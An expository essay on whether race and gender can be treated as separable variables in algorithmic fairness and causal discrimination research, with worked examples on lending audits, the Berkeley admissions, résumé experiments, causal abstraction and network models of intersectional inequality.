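Researchers in algorithmic fairness usually treat race as a fixed attribute of individuals. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) think race is more accurately described as relational, and as a property of institutions and larger social structures. They worry that the usual practice directs attention to the wrong cause. Suppose a lender refuses more Black applicants mainly because their account balances are lower, and the balances are lower partly because earlier lenders refused mortgages to their parents. An analyst who reports a 15-point "effect of race" attributes the gap to a trait of the applicants and leaves out the earlier lenders, who don't appear in the applicants' data. Hanna and colleagues point to health research, where mistaking race, rather than racial stratification, for the root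 cause of a disparity can lead to ineffective policies. Many health researchers now study the effects of racism instead.

An analyst could answer part of this objection by keeping the column and calling the 15 points a gap. But a table with one row per applicant has nowhere to record what the earlier lenders did, so no calculation on it can show it.

The column also conceals a choice, because "race" can refer to several different things. Following the sociologist Wendy Roth, Hanna and colleagues distinguish these dimensions:

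| Dimension | What it records | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How a person describes herself in her own words | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | The box she ticks on a form | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | The race other people take her to be | Discrimination, segregation |
| Reflected race | The race she thinks other people take her to be | Perceived discrimination |
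| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, segregation |

They divide observed race further into judgements from appearance alone, which matter most for racial profiling in public places, and judgements that also draw on accent or surname, which matter more for jobs and housing.

Using the wrong dimension of race can hide part of a disparity. Suppose a loan officer approves 80% of the men who look white to him and 50% of those who look Black, and one in ten of the men who tick "Black" on the form look white to him. He then approves 53% of the men who tick "Black". If every man who ticks "white" also looks white to him, an auditor who relies on the boxes will find a gap of 27 percentage points, although the gap between the men he sees as white and those he sees as Black is 30.

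Researchers often don't know which dimension of race their data records. The field's best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared its scores for Black and white defendants using data from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had decided each defendant's race.

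These distinctions only partly support the relational view. A researcher could store all five dimensions as separate columns, which would replace one attribute of each person with five. Observed race fits the view best because two loan officers may classify the same applicant differently, so recording it accurately would require an entry for each pair of officer and applicant.

### Modularity and the Berkeley admissions

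A more ambitious argument comes from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Their target is the use of causal models to decide whether a practice is fair. Such models are supposed to answer a question that *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) puts in terms of race: would this person's treatment have been different if their race, and only their race, had been different? Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the question rests on a mistake about what race and sex are. (They write "sex" where earlier sections have "gender", because they think the variable in these models stands for bodily features.) Their argument has four steps:

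1. A causal model needs *modularity*, the assumption that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same.
2. A modular model that includes sex needs a "sex-on-its-own", which stays the same when its supposed effects change.
3. Sex as a social status consists partly in those supposed effects, such as which subjects people consider suitable for women.
4. The model therefore misdescribes sex.

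Their main example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a causal graph in which sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department:

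department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

He treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. An invented university with two departments and the same overall rates shows how the calculation works:

| | Share of men applying | Share of women applying | Admission rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 60% | 37.5% | 60% |
| History | 40% | 62.5% | 20% |
| Overall admission rate | 44% | 35% | |

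The direct effect of sex is zero, since each department admits men and women at the same rate. The whole nine-point gap comes from the choice of department. A researcher can check this by calculating that the university would admit 44% of women if they applied to maths as often as men do. This calculation changes f, how applicants choose departments, but not g, how departments choose applicants, so it is legitimate only if the two mechanisms are modular.

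Modularity can fail for ordinary reasons, so its failure doesn't by itself show that something is socially constructed. A maths department has a limited number of places, so its admission rate would fall if many more women applied. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that the mechanisms in a carburettor can't all change independently either.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see a deeper failure in the model. Maths, in their phrase, is "a male-y thing". More men than women apply to study it, and people associate it with men. If women applied as often as men, maths would no longer have that meaning, and being a woman would no longer include being seen as unsuited to it. But the model requires the researcher to keep using the actual world's meaning of "woman" in a world where part of the basis for that meaning is gone.

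### Causes and constituents

The third step depends on the difference between causal and constitutive relations. When a thrown rock breaks a window, the throw is a separate event from the breakage it causes, and it comes first. A *constitutive relation* makes a thing what it is. A water molecule consists of two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom, and the bonded atoms don't produce the molecule later. A chemist couldn't find out what water does without one of its hydrogen atoms, because removing one leaves a different substance with different properties.

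Causation and constitution are easy to confuse because both can answer a "why" question. John is Catholic because his parents raised him Catholic, which is a cause. He is also Catholic because he holds certain beliefs and takes part in certain practices, which is what being Catholic consists in.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to show what goes wrong when a model treats the practices and beliefs that make up a category as effects of it. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the direct effect of being Catholic on some outcome, apart from any effect of Sunday Mass, papal infallibility or belief in the resurrection. A modular diagram lets the researcher replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for every Catholic in the world, while "Catholic" keeps its meaning and all its other effects. But a religion without the Mass would not be the Catholicism whose effects the researcher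 set out to measure.

Individuals can depart from the pattern without changing the category. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example, Clara rejects Pope Francis and has not been to Mass since she was six, but she is still a Catholic, and the Pope's place in Catholicism is unchanged. This limits the argument, because one woman who applies to study maths does not change what maths or being a woman means. A researcher can therefore ask, without imagining a different society, whether the department would have admitted her if her form had said "male". Asking what would happen if *all* women applied as men do would require imagining one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that researchers care about individual cases only as evidence of general patterns. That is true of most social science, but a discrimination lawsuit can depend on a single applicant.

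Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the third step with another thought experiment. An admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that concerns the law. If parents and teachers steered people with attached earlobes away from maths, and everyone thought them unsuited to it, rejecting them would be wrong in the way that sex discrimination is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann infer that a group that can be discriminated against must consist in more than a shared trait.

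The example shows that the wrong depends on a social pattern, but not that the pattern is part of the group. Someone could say that attached earlobes are the same trait in both cases, and that rejecting people for them is worse in the second because of how everyone else treats those people. Similarly, mocking an accent is worse where its speakers already face contempt, but it is the same accent. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that a full defence of the social view of sex and race would need a separate work.

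They also give no rule for telling constituents from effects. Is living in a poorer neighbourhood part of what being Black in the United States consists in, or is it a result of being Black? Two researchers could accept the whole argument and still disagree about which variables a model may separate. (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of constitutive relations, on which such disagreements could at least become explicit.)

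The answer affects the figures in an audit. Suppose that 9 of the 15 points between the lender's approval rates for white and Black men arise because it marks down certain neighbourhoods. An analyst who treats neighbourhood as a separate variable will report a direct effect of race of 6 points, while one who treats it as part of how race works will report 15, even though they agree on everything the lender did. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) makes this point about race and wages, and warns that an analyst who keeps adding intermediate variables can make the direct effect of race disappear. An analyst who defines discrimination as the direct effect would then find none.

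### From one category to two

This argument doesn't show that race is inseparable from *gender*. Haslanger's definition of race doesn't mention gender. Tenancy and employment are both social relations, but a person can be a tenant and an employee without either being part of the other. Someone could agree that race and gender are both social statuses and still think that a Black woman holds two distinct statuses, whose effects might even add up.

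The claim that race and gender are inseparable needs a further premise, usually called *mutual constitution*: race consists partly in relations of gender, and gender partly in relations of race. Crenshaw observed that the stereotype of women as passive and dependent does not extend to Black women, which gives the premise some plausibility. If being a woman consists partly in facing such expectations, and the expectations differ by race, then race helps determine what it is to be a woman.

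Writers disagree about how literally to take the idea of mutual constitution. According to the philosopher Ann Garry, whom Bernstein quotes, María Lugones held that systems of oppression "literally constitute each other". Garry herself says that gender oppression "works through and is shaped by" racism and other systems, which could be true even if racism were only one of its causes. *Not additive, not defined* (2021) examined all 379 articles in women's studies journals that discussed both intersectionality and mutual constitution. It found that the articles' only major shared understanding of mutual constitution was that it excludes an additive or binary approach.

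We can name race and gender separately and still claim, without contradiction, that they constitute each other. Similarly, we can name buyers and sellers separately, although nobody can be a buyer unless somebody else is a seller. Describing a sale explains both roles. A defender of mutual constitution needs a similar description of the practices that make people both raced and gendered. Lugones looked for one in colonial rule. Without such a description, the account of race refers to gender and the account of gender refers back to race, so a reader who understood neither would learn nothing.

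Even a successful account of race and gender as relations might not rule out recording them in separate columns. A sale creates a buyer and a seller at the same time, but an economist can still record what each gains. The objection to the gender coefficient would have to be that it has no single meaning across races, and whether that is true depends on how much of gender is racial.

### Bernstein's priority of the whole

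Bernstein tries to say more precisely what "inseparable" could mean. It can't mean that nobody could have one attribute without the other, since many women are not Black. It also can't mean that one is unthinkable without the other, since a Black woman can wonder how her life would have gone if she had been a man.

She then asks whether the categories "Black" and "woman" survive when they combine. If combining destroys them, as baking destroys the eggs in a cake, then Black women are neither Black nor women, and nobody can describe obstacles that women of different races share. If the categories survive, like the beams in a house, then Bernstein has to explain how the combined category differs from its parts put together.

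Interaction would be enough to explain some cases. The novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie has described being stopped at the entrance of a hotel in Nigeria, where staff assume that a Nigerian woman arriving alone is a sex worker. Her nationality and her gender could each contribute to this treatment while remaining distinct. But people who believe in mutual constitution want a stronger relation than interaction, so Bernstein proposes that the combined category is *explanatorily prior*. We normally explain a combination by its parts. Someone is a tall, curly-haired person because she is tall and has curly hair. Bernstein reverses this order for social categories. Being a Black woman explains being Black and being a woman, much as a circle comes before the two semicircles it can be divided into.

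Part of her evidence is that the combined category is informative about its parts. Racist norms about Black women's hair, for example, reveal something about the norms for Black people and for women. But something can be informative without being an explanation, as smoke is informative about the fire that causes it. The proposal also has trouble explaining why white women are women, since they aren't Black women. If each combination explains womanhood for its own members, we still don't know what makes all of them women, which was Naomi Zack's worry about intersectionality.

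For the lender's table, an analyst who follows Bernstein would favour the model with one variable and four values. This model fits the same approval rates as the saturated model, but the analyst would treat the rates for Black women and white women as basic and average them to get a rate for women.

### Properties in place of things

Jorba and Rodó-Zárate (2019), in *Beyond mutual constitution*, think the debate has gone wrong by treating categories as objects. If race and gender are objects, we have to ask whether they collide, blend or build each other. In *Metaphors of Intersectionality*, they argue that this is why even newer metaphors than Crenshaw's crossroads leave people imagining separate units that mix or combine. They would prefer to treat gender, race and class as properties, like an apple's colour and shape, which don't need to be joined together and aren't made of each other.

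On this account, each category keeps its own character, although the categories can deeply affect one another. The *experience* at the intersection is new, and it emerges from having several properties at once in a particular society. *Intersectionality as emergence* (2024) develops this idea into a general framework for claims about the experiences of groups such as Black women.

This view threatens statistical practice much less than mutual constitution does. The lender can keep separate columns for race and gender, since they remain distinct properties, and can look for distinctive outcomes by adding an interaction term or recording a further outcome, such as co-signer requirements. But the view gives up the strongest form of inseparability, so someone who thinks that Black and white women don't share a gender at all will reject its claim that they share a property.

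### Changing a name on a résumé

Many social scientists who study discrimination agree that nobody can change a person's race while everything else stays the same, but they say they don't need to. In one experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictional résumés with names associated with either white or Black Americans, and the résumés with white-sounding names got more callbacks. The experiment revealed something about race even though no applicant's race changed. There are three main accounts of what did change.

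Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, say that the cause is the employer's *perception* of the applicant's race. This moves the cause from the applicant to the decision-maker. It also dates the cause to the moment when the employer first perceives that race, so researchers can distinguish what came before from what might be an effect.

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a bundle of elements, some of which a researcher can change. A name would be one stick in the bundle. They accept that race is socially constructed, and take this as a reason to think that parts of it can be manipulated.

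Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, criticises both the view that an employer's perception can stand in for race throughout a causal model and the view that a name is simply a part of race. This employer's perception had nothing to do with the schools the applicant attended. The researchers also left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because people they surveyed didn't recognise them as such. That choice is hard to explain if a name is simply a part of race, but it makes sense if a name is a *signal*, which matters for the information it carries. An experimenter tests the effect of race by changing the signal to what it would have been if the applicant had been white.

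Weinberger argues that race can be a social construction and still be a status that goes beyond the signals by which people detect it. Authenticity in art is similar. A researcher who wants to know whether authenticity raises the price of a painting can't turn a forgery into an original, but can change the label and see what buyers offer. The value of authenticity is a social fact, even though authenticity is distinct from the label.

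Weinberger applies this to an example from Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018), which uses it against such tests. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who studied the effect of capes on walking would miss the point, which is that the society has ranks. Weinberger agrees, but says that giving a cape and stick to a Non-Royal is still a good way to test whether people on that pavement treat Royals better.

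Weinberger acknowledges that his signal account has limits. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics restaged it with a man in Hillary Clinton's role and a woman in Donald Trump's, copying the words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than they had liked the original, partly because he smiled so much. Gender may still have had an effect, since people judge a smile differently in a man. But if the male actor should smile less, perhaps he should also stand, joke and interrupt differently, and the list has no obvious end. Weinberger thinks that in such cases a claim about the effect of gender has no clear causal meaning. A written application avoids the problem because it contains few signals. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* takes a position further from both sides. It recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because studies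 of race often violate the conditions for inferring causation.

### What a prosecutor perceives

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reply to the account based on perception. They grant, for the sake of argument, that perceived race is the cause, and ask what a person perceives when perceiving race.

Suppose an anthropologist called Ursula visits a society that believes in witches, and shows people two versions of a scene in which a woman waves a small stick and moves her lips. In the first version she has a pointed hat and warts, and in the second she has neither. Observers see a witch casting a spell in the first and a lady talking to herself in the second. The behaviour they perceive has therefore changed too, although Ursula might describe the experiment as changing only the woman's perceived status.

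Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that perceiving race works in a similar way. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when a Black man did the pushing, and more likely to classify a person as Black if he wore low-status clothes. Similarly, a prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest will find a record with no previous arrests more surprising in a Black arrestee's file than in a white arrestee's. If a researcher matches the two files on previous arrests, they will still differ in how surprising the prosecutor finds them.

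Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the usual notation hides this. Researchers write the charging decision as Y(D, X), where D is perceived race and X is everything else in the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace X with a single variable, DX, which stands for the record *of a person perceived as Black or white*. They also reject the word "interaction" because they think it implies that two separate meanings combine. By analogy, they say, the effect of reading the word "effect" is not made up of the effects of reading "e" and reading "ffect".

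The new notation adds less than it seems to. The function Y(D, X) can already assign a different outcome to every combination of race and record, just as a saturated model can. The comparison with spelling is also too strong, because a clean arrest record, unlike "ffect", would mean something to a prosecutor who didn't know the arrestee's race.

The argument is more successful against the usual interpretation of such studies. Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees with similar records at similar rates, and took this as evidence that perceived race had a limited effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that equal rates show that prosecutors don't discriminate only if prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally. If the police have been arresting Black people for conduct they ignore in white people, the same number of arrests may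 not indicate the same conduct. Another study found that prosecutors charged white people arrested for minor offences more often than Black people with similar records. Whether that is discrimination against white people depends on the same moral question, which no statistical method can answer.

The résumé experiment can be extended to two attributes, because a name usually signals gender as well as race. Replacing Lakisha with Jamal changes the perceived gender of a Black applicant, and replacing Emily with Greg changes that of a white applicant. If the gap in callbacks differs between the two pairs, race and gender interact. The callbacks can't show whether employers saw Lakisha as a woman who was also Black or saw a Black woman as a single kind of person. Asking employers what they assume about each name would be useful, but if their assumptions about Lakisha didn't follow from those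 about the other three, that would again show an interaction without proving that race and gender are inseparable.

### Disparities without causes

Descriptive statistics don't require modularity. Anyone with a way of sorting applicants and a record of the decisions can calculate the lender's four approval rates, without imagining a Black woman who is white and otherwise unchanged, or a society in which gender has lost its meaning. The same is true of the error rates in Gender Shades and the selection rates in New York's hiring audits.

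The interaction of −15 points also remains valid as a description. The relational critics question the inference from that description to causes, such as the claim that Black women's approval rate would rise by a predictable amount if the lender removed "the gender penalty" and changed nothing else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not rule out all such inferences, and they deny that empirical tests of discrimination are misguided. But they insist that anyone who runs such a test must defend a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

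Hanna and colleagues also defend descriptive studies as an important way to identify patterns of inequality, provided that researchers explain which categories they used and who assigned people to them, since both choices can change the result. A lender that publishes its four approval rates should therefore say whether "Black" means that the applicant ticked a box, that a loan officer judged the applicant to be Black, or that a program inferred it from a surname.

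## Formal models of relational identity

A lender that stopped treating race and gender as columns in its data would still need some way to record who its applicants are. Philosophers, network scientists and logicians have proposed formal models that might help. These models use social norms, friendships, memberships or managers to represent part of what the columns recorded. They differ greatly in how much they can be used to calculate, and most still include some fixed attributes.

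### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to diagram what makes up a category, as well as what it causes. In a *constitutive diagram*, the boxes contain social practices, beliefs and patterns, and a line from a box to "woman" means that the contents of that box are part of what being a woman is, not an effect of it.

Suppose that in some town most part-time workers are women, loan officers expect women to stop work when they have children, and husbands usually sign for a family's debts. A relational theorist could draw each of these facts as a box connected to "woman" in a diagram, and ask how the category would change if one of them changed. If fathers stopped work as often as mothers, loan officers would have less reason to see a woman as a temporary earner, and being a woman there would mean something different. A causal modeller would instead ask how many more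 women the loan officers would approve if women stopped work as rarely as men do now and "woman" otherwise kept its meaning.

The notation could probably represent mutual constitution too, with norms about race drawn as part of "woman" and norms about gender as part of "Black". A standard causal graph can't contain a loop like this, because an effect can't come before its cause. Constitutive lines don't imply an order in time, so nothing obvious rules the loop out. The loop alone wouldn't explain the mutual constitution, so whoever draws it would still have to describe the practices behind both lines.

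Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer only a sketch. They give no rule for distinguishing constituents from effects, no way to rank practices by importance, and nothing to calculate. Their diagram is meant to give people something definite to debate. Once it includes loan officers' view of women as temporary earners, people can argue about whether a lending rule that relies on that view is unfair, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann treat as a further, moral question.

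### Causal abstraction

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection about modularity applies when race and the things that make it up appear in one causal model. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard put them in separate models, one more detailed than the other.

They explain the idea with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it pecks because the object is crimson or because the object is red. The detailed model has a variable for the exact shade, and the simple model has a variable for the colour. An *alignment* is a rule that translates the detailed model into the simple one, here by turning crimson and scarlet into red, and cyan and turquoise into blue.

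A translation is worth having only if it preserves what causes what. This requirement is called *causal consistency*:

change the shade, then translate the result = translate the change, then change the colour

Repainting a crimson object cyan stops the bird pecking. The simple model treats this as a change from red to blue, which also stops the pecking, so the simple and detailed models agree. They also agree for scarlet and turquoise. If the bird pecked only at scarlet, the models would disagree, because changing an object from red to blue would stop the pecking if the object was scarlet but make no difference if it was crimson. "Red" would then be the wrong category for explaining the bird's behavior.

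Nobody can make an object red without making it some particular shade of red. This dependence would violate modularity if redness and shade were in a single causal model, but it is harmless if they are in separate models, because modularity has to hold only within each model.

Race takes the place of colour, and the detailed model contains whatever features one's theory says race consists in. On a "thin" view, these are appearance and ancestry. "Thick" views add social facts, such as housing and employment, or the philosopher Charles Mills's seven criteria, which include culture, experience and how people identify themselves. On this account, race causes worse treatment if changing some of these features so that the person's race changes would also change how others treat them.

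The résumé experiment, in which white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks, then involves two alignments. One translates everything about a person into a race. The other throws away everything that isn't on the résumé. Each résumé could belong to many different people, and Mossé and colleagues assign it the race most common among them. If both alignments are causally consistent, the experiment measures an effect of race:

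P(callback | race set to white) − P(callback | race set to Black) = P(callback | résumé says Greg) − P(callback | résumé says Jamal)

The quantity on the right is what the experimenters observed, and its equality with the quantity on the left is an assumption. Suppose that replacing Greg with Jamal lowers the chance of a callback by 3 percentage points, and replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 9. Both changes make it more likely that the applicant is Black. "The effect of race" could then be 3 or 9, and the average of 6 describes neither change. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, where the average is close to almost all the separate effects, but they concede that deciding how close it must be is partly a moral judgement. They also leave open whether any plausible definition of race would meet this standard across many settings.

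Even a consistent alignment doesn't determine which people to compare. In an in-person test, for example, a man and a woman with the same résumé might apply for a job, both in skirts. Mossé and colleagues argue that the experimenter may have a good reason to hold dress fixed, because she wants to know whether employers treat a man who defies the norms as well as a woman who follows them. This is their reply to the objection that, if dress is part of gender, she has failed to vary all of it. She can accept that dress is part of gender and still choose this comparison. In a model with only one level, holding dress fixed would imply that it is separate from gender.

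They prefer this approach to Weinberger's, which treats a name as a signal of race. They argue that, to avoid the modularity problem altogether, Weinberger would also have to treat universities, neighbourhoods and subordination as signals. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, the thin view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

The framework can also represent a change in what a category means, by changing the alignment. Mossé and colleagues give the example of Oona, who isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if childhood were different, so that parents didn't supervise what children watch. The corresponding questions for the lender are whether it would approve a woman if she were a man, or if being a woman no longer included the expectation that she will stop work. Mossé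 and colleagues define a kind of discrimination for each question and don't choose between them. Both kinds are causal, so Mossé and colleagues think Hu and Kohler-Hausmann were wrong to take constitutive explanations as a reason to give up causal ones.

They have much less to offer on the intersection of race and gender. They mention but set aside the view that race, class and gender constitute one another, and suggest that a researcher could build race out of class and gender in one context, and gender out of class and race in another. That would avoid circularity within any one model, but an audit of how a lender treats Black women needs race and gender at the same time.

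One of their examples does suggest a way to handle combinations. If employers treat men who conform to gender norms very differently from men who don't, then "man" covers two groups that get different treatment, and a variable with four values (conforming and nonconforming men and women) will be more consistent. By the same reasoning, gender has no single effect in the case of the original lender, which penalises white women by 10 points and Black women by 25. One variable with four values, such as "Black woman", would fix this, but so would separate variables for race and gender with an interaction term. Consistency, like the saturated model, therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

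### Networks of friends and colleagues

Disadvantage can also arise from whom people choose to know. Martin-Gutierrez, Cartier van Dissel and Karimi (2024), in *Intersectional inequalities in social networks*, study a model in which each person belongs to one group in every dimension, such as race and gender, and decides whether to form a tie with each other person. The decision works like tossing one biased coin per dimension. The tie forms only if every coin comes up heads, so its probability is a product:

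probability of a tie = (preference by race) × (preference by gender)

A person's popularity is the number of ties that others form with her. It stands in for support, visibility and access to opportunities.

Suppose 30% of a company's staff are Black, 30% are women, and employees choose whom to ask for advice. For both race and gender, everyone has a preference of 0.8 for their own group and 0.2 for the other. A Black woman asks another Black woman with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a white woman or a Black man with probability 0.16 each, and a white man with probability 0.04.

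If race and gender are uncorrelated, Black women make up 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the staff. A Black woman can then expect advice-seekers from this share of the company:

0.09 × 0.64 + 0.42 × 0.16 + 0.49 × 0.04 = 0.144

The same calculation gives the other groups' popularity. It also shows what happens if the company still has 30% women and 30% Black staff, but most of the women are Black:

| | Share, uncorrelated | Popularity | Share, correlated | Popularity |
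|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9% | 0.144 | 25% | 0.202 |
| White women | 21% | 0.236 | 5% | 0.178 |
| Black men | 21% | 0.236 | 5% | 0.178 |
| White men | 49% | 0.384 | 65% | 0.442 |

When race and gender are uncorrelated in the company, people who belong to two minorities do worse than people who belong to one. Once the two are correlated, white women and Black men do worst, although nobody's preferences have changed. Each of these groups has shrunk from 21% of the company to 5%, so its members have far fewer colleagues who share both their race and their gender, while 90% of the company now shares exactly one of the two with them.

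A single-axis test would hardly detect this change. Women's average popularity falls only from 0.208 to 0.198, because the gain for Black women nearly cancels the loss for white women.

The reason lies in how the ties add up. Write F for the share of each group in the company, h₁ for preferences by race and h₂ for preferences by gender. The popularity of someone with race r₁ and gender r₂ is a sum over every race s₁ and gender s₂ among the people choosing:

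popularity(r₁, r₂) = Σ F(s₁, s₂) × h₁(s₁, r₁) × h₂(s₂, r₂)

If race and gender are uncorrelated, F is itself a product of the share of each race and the share of each gender, so the sum splits into two factors:

popularity(r₁, r₂) = [Σ f₁(s₁) × h₁(s₁, r₁)] × [Σ f₂(s₂) × h₂(s₂, r₂)]

The factor is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for either minority and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 for either majority. Multiplying the race factor by the gender factor gives 0.144 for Black women, 0.236 for white women and for Black men, and 0.384 for white men.

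With correlation, the sum no longer splits. Popularity is the average of a product, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus their covariance. Here the covariance is

0.6 × 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.09) = 0.058

where 0.6 is the difference between the two preferences, and the bracket is the extra share of Black women that the correlation creates. The model adds 0.058 to the popularity of Black women and white men and subtracts it from that of white women and Black men, which accounts for every change in the table. The correction is zero only if race and gender are uncorrelated or people have no preference in one of the dimensions. In this company, Black women overtake white women and Black men once they make up about 22% of the staff.

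The correlated company has a large interaction between race and gender. Adding the two disadvantages gives a predicted popularity of −0.086 for Black women, and multiplying them gives 0.072, but the actual figure is 0.202. Yet every employee applies one preference about race and a separate one about gender, with no distinct reaction to Black women. The interaction comes entirely from who else works there. As with the lender's two branches, an interaction in the results does not show that anyone's preferences about race and gender interact.

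Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish three notions of intersectional inequality. It is *simple* if adding a dimension changes the size of a gap, *emergent* if it produces a pattern that one dimension cannot produce, and *nonlinear* if no weighted sum of the separate advantages gives the combined one. They measure a group's advantage as the chance that a random member has more ties than a random outsider, minus the chance that the member has fewer. For a system with two groups in each of two dimensions and equally strong preferences throughout, they prove that emergent patterns require correlated attributes. In one such pattern, each minority is at an advantage overall, but people who belong to both are at a clear disadvantage.

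Their definition of nonlinear inequality is rather easy to satisfy. If two disadvantages simply multiply, no fixed weighted sum will reproduce the result as preferences vary, so the result counts as irreducible. But multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, as with King's incomes. A more useful finding is that the advantage of women as a group is always a weighted combination of the advantages of the smaller groups within it, so they recommend taking combinations such as "Black women" as the basic units of analysis. This finding resembles Bernstein's view that the whole comes first, but it follows from arithmetic and would hold even if race and gender were entirely separate.

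They tested the model on friendships that 41,880 American students in 70 communities reported in a 1994–95 survey. They estimated the students' preferences by grade, race and gender from these friendships, and used the preferences to predict how far each group's popularity would differ from everyone else's. The predictions accounted for 92% of the variation, but this is limited support for the model because the researchers predicted inequalities in the same friendships from which they had estimated the preferences. The real gaps were also only about two-thirds as large as predicted (the slope was 0.659), which the researchers describe as a slight overestimate. Most importantly, the 92% is for groups such as girls or Black students, not combinations such as Black girls, so it doesn't test the intersectional part of the theory.

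Black students were the least popular racial group and boys were less popular than girls, yet Black boys had a small average advantage in the 8th and 12th grades.

*The hidden architecture of connections* (2024) compared several models of how students might combine their preferences when choosing friends. The model that best described the data gave students a separate preference on each dimension and had them judge each one independently. Students seem to have chosen friends roughly as if race and gender were separate considerations, which is some evidence against inseparability in this setting. The evidence is weak because all the models treated the students' recorded race and gender as given.

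This model represents ties between people, but it still does not treat race and gender as relational, at least in Haslanger's sense. The researcher assigns them before any ties form, and nothing that happens in the network can change them. The equation for ties also assumes that a man's reluctance to approach women is the same whatever the woman's race, which Spelman denies.

### Overlapping memberships

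A *hypergraph* is a network in which a link can join any number of people instead of just two, so a whole church or trade union can be a single link. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, trace the idea to the sociologist Georg Simmel, who in 1908 described personal identity as an intersection of social circles. He thought that people in modern cities felt more distinctive because they worshipped, worked and relaxed with different groups, while earlier generations had done all three with the same group. In the 1970s the mathematician Claude Berge developed the theory of hypergraphs, and the sociologist Ronald Breiger turned Simmel's idea into a method for studying groups.

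A person is the set of groups she belongs to, and a group is the set of its members. Here is a small hypergraph:

| | Church | Union | Savings club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ama | yes | yes | |
| Beth | yes | | yes |
| Carl | | yes | yes |
| Dan | | yes | |

Ama's row shows that she belongs to the church and the union. The church's column shows that its members are Ama and Beth, so half of them are in the union. If Dan, who is in the union, joins the church, that share rises to two-thirds. Ama's row stays the same, but the church, which is part of her description, has changed because it now connects her to Dan as well. A variable such as "churchgoer: yes" would not record this change.

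Simmel's circles are an attractive picture of the relational view, since other people can change what a category amounts to without changing anything recorded about its members, but it is much less clear that they fit race and gender. His circles are mostly groups in which people take part together, whereas people are treated as Black or as women by strangers who share no group with them. If we drew "Black people" and "women" as two circles, the overlap would show only that Black women are in both. There could be no interaction between the categories until someone added an outcome, such as loan approvals, and the data would then again be a table with one row per person and a column for each category.

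Weyl and colleagues use hypergraphs to redesign social media rather than to detect discrimination. They would label posts with the communities that broadly accept them, and promote posts that appeal across the divisions within a community. They credit Crenshaw with emphasising an idea of identity that Simmel had already highlighted. The two thinkers' ideas are only partly alike, because Simmel was explaining how people come to feel like individuals, while Crenshaw was explaining why courts couldn't see discrimination against Black women.

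### Relational logic

Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor (2018), in *Fairness in Relational Domains*, describe an imaginary company where younger women with older male supervisors are promoted less often than their male counterparts. The pattern depends on the employee's age and gender, the supervisor's age and gender, and the relation between the two people. A test that looks only at employees' own attributes could miss it.

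They write such patterns in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". Female(v) means that v is a woman, and Manager(u, v) means that u manages v. Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor (2019), in *A Declarative Approach to Fairness in Relational Domains*, give this definition of a protected group:

for every u: if Manager(u, v), then not SameGroup(u, v)

The protected group consists of employees whose managers all belong to a different group from their own. The auditor compares them with the other employees using a statistic such as the *risk difference*, which is the share of the protected group that the company refuses to promote minus the share of other employees it refuses to promote. The company passes if the difference is no larger than some limit δ (delta) in either direction.

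Suppose that "group" means gender and the company has 100 employees below the top level:

| | Employees | Promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose managers are all men | 25 | 5 |
| Women with at least one female manager | 25 | 15 |
| Men whose managers are all women | 25 | 5 |
| Men with at least one male manager | 25 | 15 |

The company promotes 40% of women and 40% of men, so it passes the single-axis test for gender. But it refuses promotion to 80% of the employees whose managers are all of the other gender and to 40% of the rest, a risk difference of 40 percentage points. If the same pattern holds within each race, comparing groups defined by both race and gender won't reveal the disparity either.

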